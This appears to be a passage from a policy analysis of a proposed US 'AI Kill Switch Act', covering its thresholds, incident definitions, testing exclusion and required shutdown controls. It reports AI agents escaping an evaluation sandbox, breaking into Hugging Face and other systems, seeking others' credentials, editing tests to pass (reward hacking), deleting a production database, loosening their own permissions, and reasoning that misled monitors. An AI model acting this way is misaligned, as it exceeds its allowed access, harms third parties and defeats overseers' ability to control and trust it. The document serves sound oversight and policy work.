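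A reasonable estimate is therefore that the bill would almost certainly cover three companies, probably five and perhaps seven. Bhargava also expects few companies to reach the threshold. In June, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) listed a similar number of companies that would face audits under a different House draft: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. No Chinese company is on either list, although the AI Kill Switch Act does not limit its definitions to American firms.

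### How far Homeland Security could move the thresholds

These figures are only defaults. Within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, the Secretary would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule.

The Secretary must consider four things. The first is whether the cost of complying would unduly burden small businesses. A small business is very unlikely to earn $500 million from an AI system, so this would matter only if DHS were thinking of lowering the threshold. Its inclusion suggests that the drafters expected DHS might do so. The second is the need to cover entities whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. The third is the technology's capabilities, how companies deploy it and how they make its weights available. The fourth is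 anything else the Secretary finds relevant. Oddly for this bill, the list omits how likely a model is to escape its operator's control.

DHS could use these factors to justify greatly widening or narrowing the bill's coverage. It could cut the revenue threshold to $50 million, or drop it for models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and so bring in the new laboratory and the one that sells nothing. It could write a special rule for open-weight developers. It could also raise the threshold to $20 billion, which would leave only two or three companies covered. A court might object that an "update" cannot discard a test Congress wrote, but DHS would have a good answer, because the definitions begin with "except as otherwise provided in this section".

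The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives its regulator much less discretion. A Commerce Department official could raise that bill's thresholds but not lower them. Changes would have to target the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no such goal, allows changes in either direction and requires no minimum notice. An opinion piece, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, complains that the bill gives CISA "far too much discretion". That is a fair description of how the bill handles definitions. But discretion is also the only way the bill could be extended to a model that is dangerous and cheap, which a regulator that can only raise thresholds could not do.

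### Whether money is a good measure of danger

The same piece argues that revenue and computing power are poor proxies for how dangerous a rogue agent is. The case against computing power is better developed. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, criticizes laws that count the arithmetic operations used in training, such as California's, which sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. The paper points out that better data and designs can replace some of the computation needed for a capable model. Google DeepMind's Griffin, for example, performed about as well as conventional models after training on less than a sixth as much text. Developers can also use distillation to get powerful capabilities with a fraction of the computation.

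As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more training. The amount of training a fixed dollar threshold allows therefore rises along with the frontier, and companies behind the frontier stay exempt. But the threshold also comes to exempt models as dangerous as those it once covered. If the price of reaching a given capability halved every year, matching a model that cost $400 million in computing in 2026 would cost $100 million in 2028 and $50 million in 2029. The 2029 model would be exempt, even though whatever worried Congress about the 2026 model would apply equally to it.

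Distillation is a more immediate gap in the bill's coverage, because the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention it. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, set thresholds for both the number of computing operations and their cost ($100 million), and it expressly included models distilled from ones above those thresholds. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS would have to argue that a company that spent $20 million copying a $500 million model had "utilized" the computing behind the original.

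Revenue is an even weaker proxy for danger, because it measures how many people pay for a model. The two are somewhat related, since a widely used model can do harm in many places at once. But the July break-in involved a prototype that had earned no revenue.

The argument for a simple threshold is that companies need to know whether a law covers them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn themselves accept this, and warn that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty. In comments on a Californian policy report, staff at the Institute for Law & AI called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and proposed adding tests of what a model can do (LawAI, 2025). New York's legislators chose a simpler test, agreeing to replace the computing-cost thresholds with a $500 million revenue requirement, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

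The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold spares small firms, but it may be hard to check. The Act counts only revenue from a covered technology, so DHS would first have to work out which models cost more than $100 million and then divide revenue from subscriptions, marketplace sales and software bundles among them. California's $500 million test uses a company's total revenue, which an auditor can certify. OpenAI and Anthropic are so far above the Act's threshold that DHS would not need precise figures for them. Precise figures would matter for companies near the threshold, which are also the ones with a reason to dispute them.

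The thresholds are a sensible way to choose who should bear the cost of compliance. They are much worse at finding the models most likely to need stopping, partly because a model that falls below either threshold is not covered. The European Union's AI Act addresses the weakness of its own computing threshold by letting developers argue that a model above it is safe and letting regulators add dangerous models below it. DHS could include something similar in its annual rule, but the bill does not require it to.

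The FRONTIER Act relies more on spending. Its requirements for large developers begin once a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. The totals are recalculated on the first day of every month. If the new laboratory had spent that much before it released its model on 1 March 2027, it would have met the FRONTIER Act's test on 1 April, nine months before the AI Kill Switch Act applied to it.

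## Which events would allow a shutdown order

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". A model's power or weak safeguards would not be sufficient grounds. The bill covers four kinds of incident: interference with an instruction to shut a model down, unintended conduct that causes mass harm, concealment from a monitor, and a loss-of-control scenario. None of them counts if it happens during testing. Companies would have to report the same incidents to DHS.

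### Interference, mass harm and concealment

The House bill covers sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful shutdown instruction, but does not specify who has to do the interfering. A model that rewrote the script meant to stop it would qualify, as would an employee who refused to run the script or a hacker who disabled it. The instruction could come from one of the company's engineers or, presumably, from DHS. If DHS instructions count, a company that defied one shutdown order might give the Secretary grounds for another. The bill does not mention failed attempts. "Interference" probably includes an attempt that delayed a shutdown by a few minutes, but perhaps not one that had no effect.

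Mass harm is the only category with a minimum level of harm. A model's conduct must cause at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages, and a developer or operator must not have intended it. This probably includes deliberate misuse by outsiders, such as a criminal using a model to cripple a port, because the developer would not have intended that. The bill does not define economic damages or explain whether to add small losses together. If a model gave a million people the same wrong tax advice and each lost $100, the total would be $100 million, and DHS would have to decide whether to count the losses as a single incident.

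Concealment means that a model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The model itself must do the hiding, but no harm has to follow. The reference to capabilities may have little effect, because a model has the most reason to hide a capability when someone is testing for it, and the testing exclusion would then apply.

### Loss of control

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a covered technology, outside testing, pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". It gives four examples:

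- The model disobeys its developer or operator in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or is otherwise "high-stakes".
- It changes operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation.
- It subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

The word "including" introduces the four examples, and courts normally take it to mean that a list is not exhaustive, so conduct that resembles none of them could still qualify. The bill sets a minimum level of harm for mass harm but not for loss of control, and a court would probably conclude that the drafters left it out on purpose. That would weaken the argument, which a company might make, that the examples show Congress had serious events in mind.

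There is good reason for the bill to cover more than mass harm. A model that has just copied its own weights may not have hurt anyone yet, and by the time it does, its developer may be unable to stop it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer's most serious incident killed nobody and reached only five customer datasets, so a bill limited to mass harm would probably not have covered that incident.

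The word "goal" is a bigger problem. In Lieu's example of the boy sent out for milk, a boy who robbed a bank to cover the higher price would still be pursuing the goal his father gave him. The problem would be his method, so the definition would be too narrow to cover the sponsor's own example. One could argue that robbing the bank had become a goal in its own right, but then almost any unwanted step an agent takes would count as an unintended goal, and the definition would cover a great many ordinary mistakes.

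The bill also leaves unclear whose intentions matter. It mentions operators and users separately but defines neither. Suppose a user tricks a model into writing ransomware. This fits the wording of the definition, because the model is pursuing the user's goal, which neither the developer nor the operator intended. But most people would call it misuse rather than loss of control.

Much of the wording resembles that of an earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Under that bill, any of seven kinds of behaviour is a loss-of-control scenario.

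| S. 2938 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|
| Acts contrary to its instructions or programming | An example, but only in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context |
| Deviates from rules set by its designers or operators | No equivalent |
| Alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation | An example |
| Operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended | No equivalent |
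| Pursues goals different from the intended ones | The general test |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An example |
| Otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Gains unauthorised access to its own weights (an example) |

The Senate bill, S. 2938, has a broader definition, but an incident under it would not lead to a shutdown order. The bill would create a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and measure how likely they are to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term includes loss of control, attempts at it, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge of a system. Developers would have to take part before they could release a model. The bill does not exclude behaviour seen in tests, since the programme would exist to look for it there. Counting too many incidents would do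 little harm in a research programme, but it matters much more when each one could allow an official to switch off a product.

### Coding agents and the number of reports

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for completing a task in an unintended way to get a better score. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a program until it passes its tests might edit the tests instead. OpenAI reports that current frontier models still do this, mostly through simple shortcuts such as finding the answer on a public website. In a more elaborate case, an OpenAI agent told to recreate a software package during training exploited an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

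If an agent did something similar in a customer's project, whether the bill applied would depend on how DHS read the word "goal". The customer wanted working code and the agent pursued a passing grade, so on a literal reading this would be a loss-of-control scenario. If "goal" means the task the customer set, the agent was still pursuing that task, though dishonestly, and the bill would not apply.

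Lieu describes a more damaging case from April, in which an AI agent deleted a software company's production database. The agent wrote afterwards that it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch and should have asked first. This looks more like the bill's example of a model that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes context, but that example covers only instructions from a developer or operator. A business that rents a coding agent might be an operator, because it runs the agent, or just a user, because the AI company runs the underlying model.

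An agent that changes its own settings so that it no longer needs permission to run commands fits the example about safety restrictions almost exactly. The change could be a covered incident even if the agent then did exactly what the customer wanted and broke nothing. Misunderstanding a request or writing bad code would not qualify, because the agent is still trying to do what it was asked.

Nobody knows how many reports this would produce, but Anthropic's search for break-ins gives an idea of the scale. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mainly from tests, training and similar work, for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. However, unauthorised access to a real company's systems is a narrow criterion. If an agent pursued an unintended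 goal in one of every 100,000 transcripts in a commercial collection of that size, the company would have about 4,800 incidents to report. At one in 10,000, it would have about 48,000.

The bill has no exception for trivial incidents. Its exception for trivial violations corrected within 30 days covers only a company's own breaches of the law. Because the duty to report begins when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that monitored its agents closely would have far more to report than one that didn't.

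With so many minor incidents on file, DHS could almost always find grounds for some kind of order against any large developer. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so DHS could not take a model offline just because an agent had edited some tests. Proportionality would therefore be the main limit on the Secretary's power, but the bill does not define it.

### When a test stops being a test

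Testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and companies would have a reason to test less if every instance they provoked counted as an incident. In the sponsors' press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, mentions controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. Either attempt would be a serious covered incident in ordinary use but is a useful result in a contained test.

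The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. The bill does not define other structured testing or address what happens if a model leaves the environment during the test.

Several critics think the exclusion would apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* says an event "contained within a deliberate evaluation" would fall entirely outside the law. The opinion piece in CyberScoop makes a similar objection, that the bill leaves out the scenarios that prompted it. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) says more cautiously that the break-in "may not itself qualify for a shutdown order".

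The wording partly supports these critics. The drafters specified a controlled environment for red-teaming, which would have been unnecessary if all structured testing took place in one. "Other structured testing" therefore seems to include tests in uncontrolled environments. OpenAI was still running its evaluation when the agents reached Hugging Face, and the agents were still trying to pass it.

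The opposite reading is that a model leaves the test when it leaves the controlled environment. Hugging Face's production servers were not part of ExploitGym, and the company had not agreed to be a target. Testing is "structured" because somebody plans what the model may do and where, and nobody planned for the agents to act on those servers. On this view, only the agents' conduct inside the sandbox was testing.

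The second reading fits the exclusion's purpose better, since a researcher can run a safe test without legal protection for attacks on strangers. But the text doesn't settle the question, and federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. The drafters may not have considered an escape. The posted draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The sponsors still kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement.

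### OpenAI's agents

Even if the exclusion did not apply, the break-in would have to fit one of the four categories, and loss of control is the only one it might fit. There is no sign that the agents resisted an instruction to shut down, and they killed nobody. They communicated through channels OpenAI had not authorised, but that isn't the same as hiding from a monitor, and OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests.

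The case that the definition applies became stronger as OpenAI learned more. In July, OpenAI described models that were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", which sounds like pursuing the intended goal by outrageous means. By late August, OpenAI had found that agents were adopting goals from one another. Some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access for the group. One noted in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Nobody at OpenAI had intended the agents to collect access for the group, so they fit the definition even on a narrow reading.

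Between 13 and 19 July the agents also returned to OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The cluster belonged to OpenAI, which was running the test, but was outside the sandbox. If "controlled environment" means any system the tester owns, this part of the incident might be exempt even though the attack on Hugging Face was not.

The bill may apply more clearly to the events of May than to the break-in. The first message between agents, on 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, both happened during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and developers use its scores to adjust its weights. The training is meant to improve the model rather than find its flaws, so it is probably not "structured testing", although a company might argue that any scored exercise is a test. If getting around the internet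 restrictions counted as changing safety restrictions or pursuing an unintended goal, it was a covered incident.

An OpenAI team saw examples in late May. If the company became aware of the incident on 26 May, its report to DHS would have been due by 10 June, a month before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could have argued that it was not yet aware, because the leaders who handled the problems in early July did not know how significant the message board was. Requiring this early report is still the most useful thing the bill might have done about the break-in, but the requirement depends on a distinction between training and testing that the text never makes.

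### Anthropic's tests

The exercises behind Anthropic's incidents did not meet the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment, because the test environment had an open internet connection. They might still fall under the testing exclusion as "other structured testing", since Anthropic and its partner had planned them.

But Claude's behavior probably was not a loss of control in the bill's sense. In July Anthropic reported no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". In September it called the models reckless, but still found that they had never deviated from trying to solve their exercises. They also had not clearly disobeyed an instruction, because none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag.

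Claude Mythos 5 nevertheless went far beyond a normal exercise. It needed an email account to upload its malicious package, and a phone number to get the account. According to Anthropic, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. DHS could argue that obtaining other people's money was a goal Anthropic had not intended. Anthropic could answer that it was a step towards capturing the flag. The "beyond the scope intended" test in S. 2938 would avoid this argument, because attacking a real company was outside the intended scope whatever Claude was trying to achieve.

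Concealment would be just as hard to establish. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. But when it later ran new monitors over the transcripts, the ones that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer. A regulator might interpret this as concealment, while Anthropic interprets it as biased reasoning. To decide between these interpretations, DHS would have to get access to the model and its records from Anthropic.

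The UK AI Security Institute's case is the hardest to classify. It was clearly a structured test, but not in a closed environment, because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. If the exclusion covers everything a model does during testing, the incident is exempt. If the exclusion ends when a model affects outsiders who have not agreed to take part, the incident might qualify even though the model never escaped.

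### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the words "has occurred"

On the facts the government has made public, the bill would not have authorised an order in the June episode with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congressman Ted Lieu's office nevertheless claims that the bill addresses the problems raised by both that episode and the break-in at Hugging Face.

Commerce acted because Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and because it feared that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models. Both concerns were about what might happen. Nobody had interfered with a shutdown, the government identified no deaths or damage, and the model had not hidden anything from a monitor. The model had found software flaws because people asked it to. DHS might have called this loss of control, since Anthropic did not intend its model to help users get past the safeguards, but the researchers'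 work was probably exempt as testing.

The bill would let the Secretary order a company to use its shutdown controls only after an incident has occurred, though the sponsors and their allies describe a power to act on risk. Lieu writes of slowing or stopping a model "that poses a catastrophic risk". Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, refers in the press release to "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill in a provision on the controls companies must maintain. When writing the rules for those controls, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company would also have to be able to suspend an account or a "use pattern" that the Secretary identified as posing a risk, and the Amazon technique might be such a pattern. Neither requirement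 would oblige a company to use these controls.

The bill would not let DHS restrict a model just for having weak safeguards, but DHS could use an unrelated minor incident as a pretext. For example, if a coding agent built on Fable 5 had recently changed its own permissions, that would count as a covered incident. A shutdown would be hard to defend as a proportionate response, but DHS might try a smaller restriction.

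### How Congress could reword the definitions

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) says it is "dangerously unclear" when an AI kill switch would be justified. Much of the uncertainty in this bill comes from a few phrases that the committee could change.

The bill could define loss of control as occurring when a model "pursues a goal, or uses means, that neither its developer nor its operator authorised". That would cover the boy who robs a bank as well as the models that attacked real companies. To exclude trivial cases, the definition could also require that the conduct endanger life, break into someone else's systems, cause substantial damage, disable a shutdown or monitoring mechanism, or give the model access to its own weights. This would exclude an agent that edited a customer's tests but might still cover one that wiped a production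 database. Companies could send DHS regular totals of the lesser cases to show whether the problem was growing. The committee could also borrow the language on attempts from S. 2938, so that a model's failed attempt to block its own shutdown would count.

The testing exclusion could apply "only while the model remains in an environment the tester controls and affects only systems whose owners have agreed to take part". It could also specify that training is not testing. Companies might object that these changes would turn honest accidents into federal incidents, but an accident would not in itself bring a penalty, because the bill's penalties are for violating its requirements, such as the duty to report.

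Adding "or is imminent" to the requirement that an incident "has occurred" would let DHS stop an attack before it caused damage. That change probably would not have allowed an order against Fable 5, because Commerce never pointed to a specific attack that was about to happen. A "credible risk" standard would have allowed one, but it might also have allowed orders against the eight other models that could produce the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Congress could let DHS order a company to disable one capability or suspend one pattern of use when there is a credible risk of mass harm, and still require an incident that had occurred or was imminent for a full shutdown.

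## The shutdown controls companies would have to keep

The bill's definitions determine when Homeland Security could order a company to act. Subsection (b) deals with whether the company would be able to. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered entity to "maintain a technical capability" to do four things:

- stop inference of a covered technology;
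- end users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or "use pattern";
- shut the technology down.

The House bill does not specify how quickly these controls must work or require companies to practise using them. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reports that developers would have to ensure their systems can be "immediately powered off", but the bill does not contain the word "immediately". Any time limit would have to come from DHS's rule.

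### How each control would work

A request to a commercial model passes through several systems before it reaches the model. The customer's software sends a prompt with an access key, a string of characters that identifies the account. A gateway checks the key and the account's limits, and rejects requests that fail. Classifiers may also screen the prompt. A router then sends it to a region, which is a group of data centres in one part of the world, and to a serving cluster there. The cluster's racks of chips hold a copy of the model's weights in memory and run the inference. The answer returns by much the same route. A large company runs many such clusters, and cloud partners sell access to the same model through their own gateways.

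Ending user access is the simplest of the four. The company sets its gateways to refuse any request for the model, or cancels the keys. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) timed one such cutoff on 12 June with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The 36th greeting got a reply, but the 37th, at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, got an error message recommending the older Claude Opus 4.8. Lutnick's letter had arrived four hours and 38 minutes earlier, and Anthropic probably spent much of that time working out what it required.

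Closing the gateways cuts off customers but leaves the clusters running, along with any work the company is doing for itself. OpenAI's prototype had no customers in July, so closing the gateways would not have affected the agents that were attacking Hugging Face, but stopping inference would have. To stop inference, a company has to halt the processes that produce outputs on every cluster in every region, including its internal test machines. The hard part is knowing where all the copies are. In July OpenAI missed one saved version and found it still in use days after the rest had stopped.

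Offering a model through cloud partners adds another step to shutting it down. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, it restored its own services first and promised to re-enable access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. The bill does not mention partners, but if a partner's staff run the model, the developer would need either a technical way to stop the partner's copies or a contract requiring the partner to stop them.

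Online services routinely block single accounts for fraud or unpaid bills. A "use pattern" is harder to suspend because the company has to recognise it across accounts that may have nothing else in common, which in practice takes a classifier. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Fable 5 and redirects requests for offensive hacking, and many questions about biology, to an older Opus model. Blocking a new pattern also takes longer than blocking an account. Anthropic announced its classifier against the Amazon technique 18 days after Lutnick's order.

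The company or the Secretary could pick out an account or pattern for suspension only if it posed a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a violation of the product's terms of service. The last ground is odd, because terms of service are a private contract and often forbid things that are legal. DHS could not use subsection (b) alone to make OpenAI remove a customer who had broken OpenAI's rules, but it is hard to see why a security department should be identifying such customers.

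The bill does not explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping its inference. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists four things that a shutdown could involve: withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying it, and banning its return until an independent review approves it. A shutdown under the bill cannot mean destroying the model, because a company under an order would have to preserve the weights. The most sensible reading is that a shutdown also ends training and removes the weights from the chips' memory, so that nobody can restart the model by accident. DHS would have to settle this in its rule, or companies might build two controls that do the same thing.

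### How much companies would have to build

Monique Bhargava, the Reed Smith partner, told TechTarget that this capability is "costly and burdensome" to build and that existing technology doesn't necessarily have it. That seems only partly right for the companies the bill would certainly cover. They already block accounts, limit how many requests each customer can send and screen prompts every day. Anthropic and OpenAI both took whole models out of use this summer. They would still have to add an up-to-date record of every running copy and a tested procedure that reaches all of them.

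The cost could be higher for a company that builds products on another firm's model. Such a company can cut off its own customers, but it cannot stop the underlying model. Bhargava expects model developers to bear most of the burden and the companies that build on their models to add further controls.

AI companies may adopt some of these controls without a law. Bhargava says that businesses are already asking AI suppliers for similar controls in their contracts, because they can no longer shut down software themselves when it runs in somebody else's data centre. But a contract protects only the customer who negotiated it. OpenAI's customers, for example, could not have used one to stop an internal test from attacking Hugging Face.

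### Throttling and the other graduated measures

The bill lists throttling among the measures that the Secretary must only "consider" requiring. That list is in the paragraph after the four required capabilities, which do not include throttling. But Congressman Ted Lieu's office says the bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend, or shut down AI models, and Lieu made the same claim about throttling in August.

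The list begins with throttling, which could mean slowing the model's outputs, limiting users' access to it or reducing the computing power it gets. The other measures are disabling or restricting one of the model's capabilities, suspending the model, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The company would match the measure to how severe and immediate the risk was. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

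The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". O'Brien, Ee and Williams used the term "deployment corrections" almost three years earlier, in a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argued that testing before release would miss some dangers. Some appear only when a model interacts with other systems or real criminals, a deceptive model might behave well during a test, and developers or users may find ways to make a model more capable after release. In their view, a company therefore needs restrictions it can apply quickly, and is more likely to act early if some of them are much milder than a shutdown.

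An agency told to consider something generally has to show that it did so, but can then decide against it. DHS could therefore issue a rule that contains the four required controls and none of the graduated ones. Its power to give orders is wider. The actions the Secretary could order after an incident "may include" the four required ones, which leaves room for others. DHS could probably order a company to throttle a model even if no rule had required the company to be able to. If the company had no way to do so, DHS would have to wait while engineers built one, or order a more drastic measure.

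This gap may not matter much for ordinary customers, since the large companies already limit how quickly each account can use a model. It matters more for a company's own agents, which may not pass through the customer gateways. The July agents took less than 13 hours to go from one foothold to administrator-level access at Hugging Face. If the model's speed was the main constraint, slowing it to a tenth would have made those steps take more than five days and given both companies more time to notice.

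The bill requires a proportionate response, and DHS's first order could be a full shutdown if the incident were serious enough. That flexibility is useful in an emergency, but it differs from Lieu's description of the response as "graduated by design: restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". If the sponsors want companies to be able to slow a model down, the simplest fix is to add throttling to the list of required controls.

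### A fault in one capability

Suppose a model handles a million customer tasks an hour. Hospitals send 200,000 of them, mostly patient records to summarize. Banks send 300,000 payments to check for fraud. Software firms send the other 500,000, and the model can run commands on a computer in 400,000 of those.

A fault then causes the model to log in to other systems with passwords it has no permission to use, in one of every 10,000 tasks that involve running commands. That makes 40 harmful tasks an hour among customers and another five among the company's own engineers, who run 50,000 command tasks an hour.

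| Measure | Harmful tasks left per hour | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts where the fault has appeared | Nearly 45 | All access, for those accounts |
| Throttle the whole model to a tenth | 4 or 5 | 900,000 tasks delayed or refused |
| Disable commands | 0 | 400,000 software tasks |
| Move command tasks to an earlier version | 0, if that version lacks the fault | 400,000 tasks go to a weaker model |
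| End customer access | 5 | All 1 million tasks |
| Stop inference or shut down | 0 | All 1 million tasks |

Suspending accounts works against customers who misuse a model. Here the fault is in the model and could appear next in any account that lets it run commands, so the company would always be acting after the fault had appeared. Ending customer access would stop most of the harm, but it would cause customers the most disruption and leave the company's own agents running.

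Throttling the whole model would cut the harm by nine-tenths, but for some customers it would be almost like an outage. A bank has to approve or refuse a card payment while the shopper waits, so a check that takes ten times as long may be useless. The company could throttle only the command tasks, which would reduce the harm just as much and delay 360,000 tasks instead of 900,000. It could also exempt some customers. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company limits how many prompts everyone can send, except for safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

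Disabling commands is clearly the best choice in this example. It ends the harm, and hospitals and banks would not notice. This works because the fault is in a feature the company can switch off separately. If the model had instead begun inserting false statements into its summaries, the company would have no separate feature to disable and would have to choose among the broader measures.

A capability that depends on the subject of a request is also harder to isolate than a tool such as a command line. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a fallback to Opus 4.8 for every topic related to biology and cybersecurity, and told developers that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger it. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to catch far fewer harmless requests, but its help page still advised against using the model for professional biology research or drug development.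 A hospital that used the model for laboratory work could therefore lose far more from a restriction on "biology" than a software firm would.

Moving to an earlier version lets customers keep working, but the earlier version may have the same fault. Older Claude models, for example, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company may have to withdraw previous versions too when it cannot tell whether going back would fix the problem.

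Like throttling, disabling a capability is only on the list of things DHS must consider. DHS might be able to require it anyway by treating "any request that lets the model run commands" as a use pattern, since companies would have to be able to suspend use patterns. That reading is plausible, but the most useful measure in a case like this shouldn't depend on it.

### What it costs to switch a model off

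The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a government order taking a major model away from its users, but it probably understates the harm such an order can do. The model had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic kept all its other models running, including the one it suggested as a replacement. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft also removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its scientific model Galactica after three days, before many other products could depend on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model once many other products include it, and say that in some industries a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic harm.

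Accidental outages show what happens when established products go down. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were disrupted at the same time for 93 minutes, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026). The companies' coding tools failed too. Businesses often plan to switch to a second supplier when the first fails, but an application can switch automatically only if engineers have set that up beforehand. Ticong adds that the switch can still go wrong if, for example, the second model lacks the right permissions or the context of the task.

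Shorter interruptions are already common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts the days on which complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times its usual daily level. Across four major services, the total rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude. Customers have therefore had some practice working without a model for a few hours. An order could last much longer, as the one against Fable 5 did. If DHS found the same fault in several companies' models, customers could lose their main and backup suppliers at the same time.

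The bill addresses this problem at the wrong stage. DHS would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rule on companies' controls. When it issued an order, the action would have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but that requirement doesn't mention the harm the order itself might do. A sensible official would weigh that harm anyway, and a court might expect it, but Congress could add a few words requiring it. Congress could also let hospitals and similar users keep a restricted version of the model where that was safe.

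A developer can only partly prepare a backup for its customers. It can send a hospital's requests to an older model, but it can't decide whether that model is good enough to summarise patient records, or train nurses to work without a model. After the Fable 5 order, Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis of the research firm Gartner advised businesses not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback and to choose a replacement for each job according to its risk. The bill wouldn't require customers to do this. It would require a company under an order to notify users as far as practicable, but that notice would come late for customers who hadn't already made plans.

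### The Clipper Chip objection

Some critics think the controls themselves would be dangerous. The opinion piece in CyberScoop calls a kill switch a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in deliberately and attackers will eventually find. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), written by lawyers and technologists for the Washington Examiner, also warns of new risks to critical infrastructure and favors rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead.

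CyberScoop's main example is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data while ensuring the government could still listen. Each chip sent an encrypted copy of the conversation's key in an extra block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, and government agencies held the means to decrypt it. Researchers found a serious flaw in 1994, and the industry still remembers the chip as a warning about mandated access.

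The computer scientist Matt Blaze found the best-known flaw in the backdoor that year. It let users evade the backdoor, whereas CyberScoop says the flaw let unauthorised parties exploit it. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to prove that the access field was genuine, but it had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until one passed, then talk with strong encryption that the government could not unlock. The episode is therefore good evidence that a control the government insists on may fail, but weaker evidence that outsiders will take it over.

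The bill also differs from Clipper in who holds the control. The government held the Clipper keys and could have listened without asking the user. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would keep the shutdown controls and DHS would send it an instruction. Subsection (b) does not require DHS to have a connection to the company's systems, a password or a copy of the weights, so an attacker who broke into DHS could not turn off ChatGPT directly from there.

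CyberScoop also concedes that Clipper put the secrecy of messages at risk, while a shutdown affects only whether a service is available. Nobody can make private conversations secret again after someone steals a key and reads them, but a company can reverse a wrongful shutdown by turning the model back on. Restoring service would not undo the harm to a hospital that lost the model during an emergency, but it would usually stop further damage.

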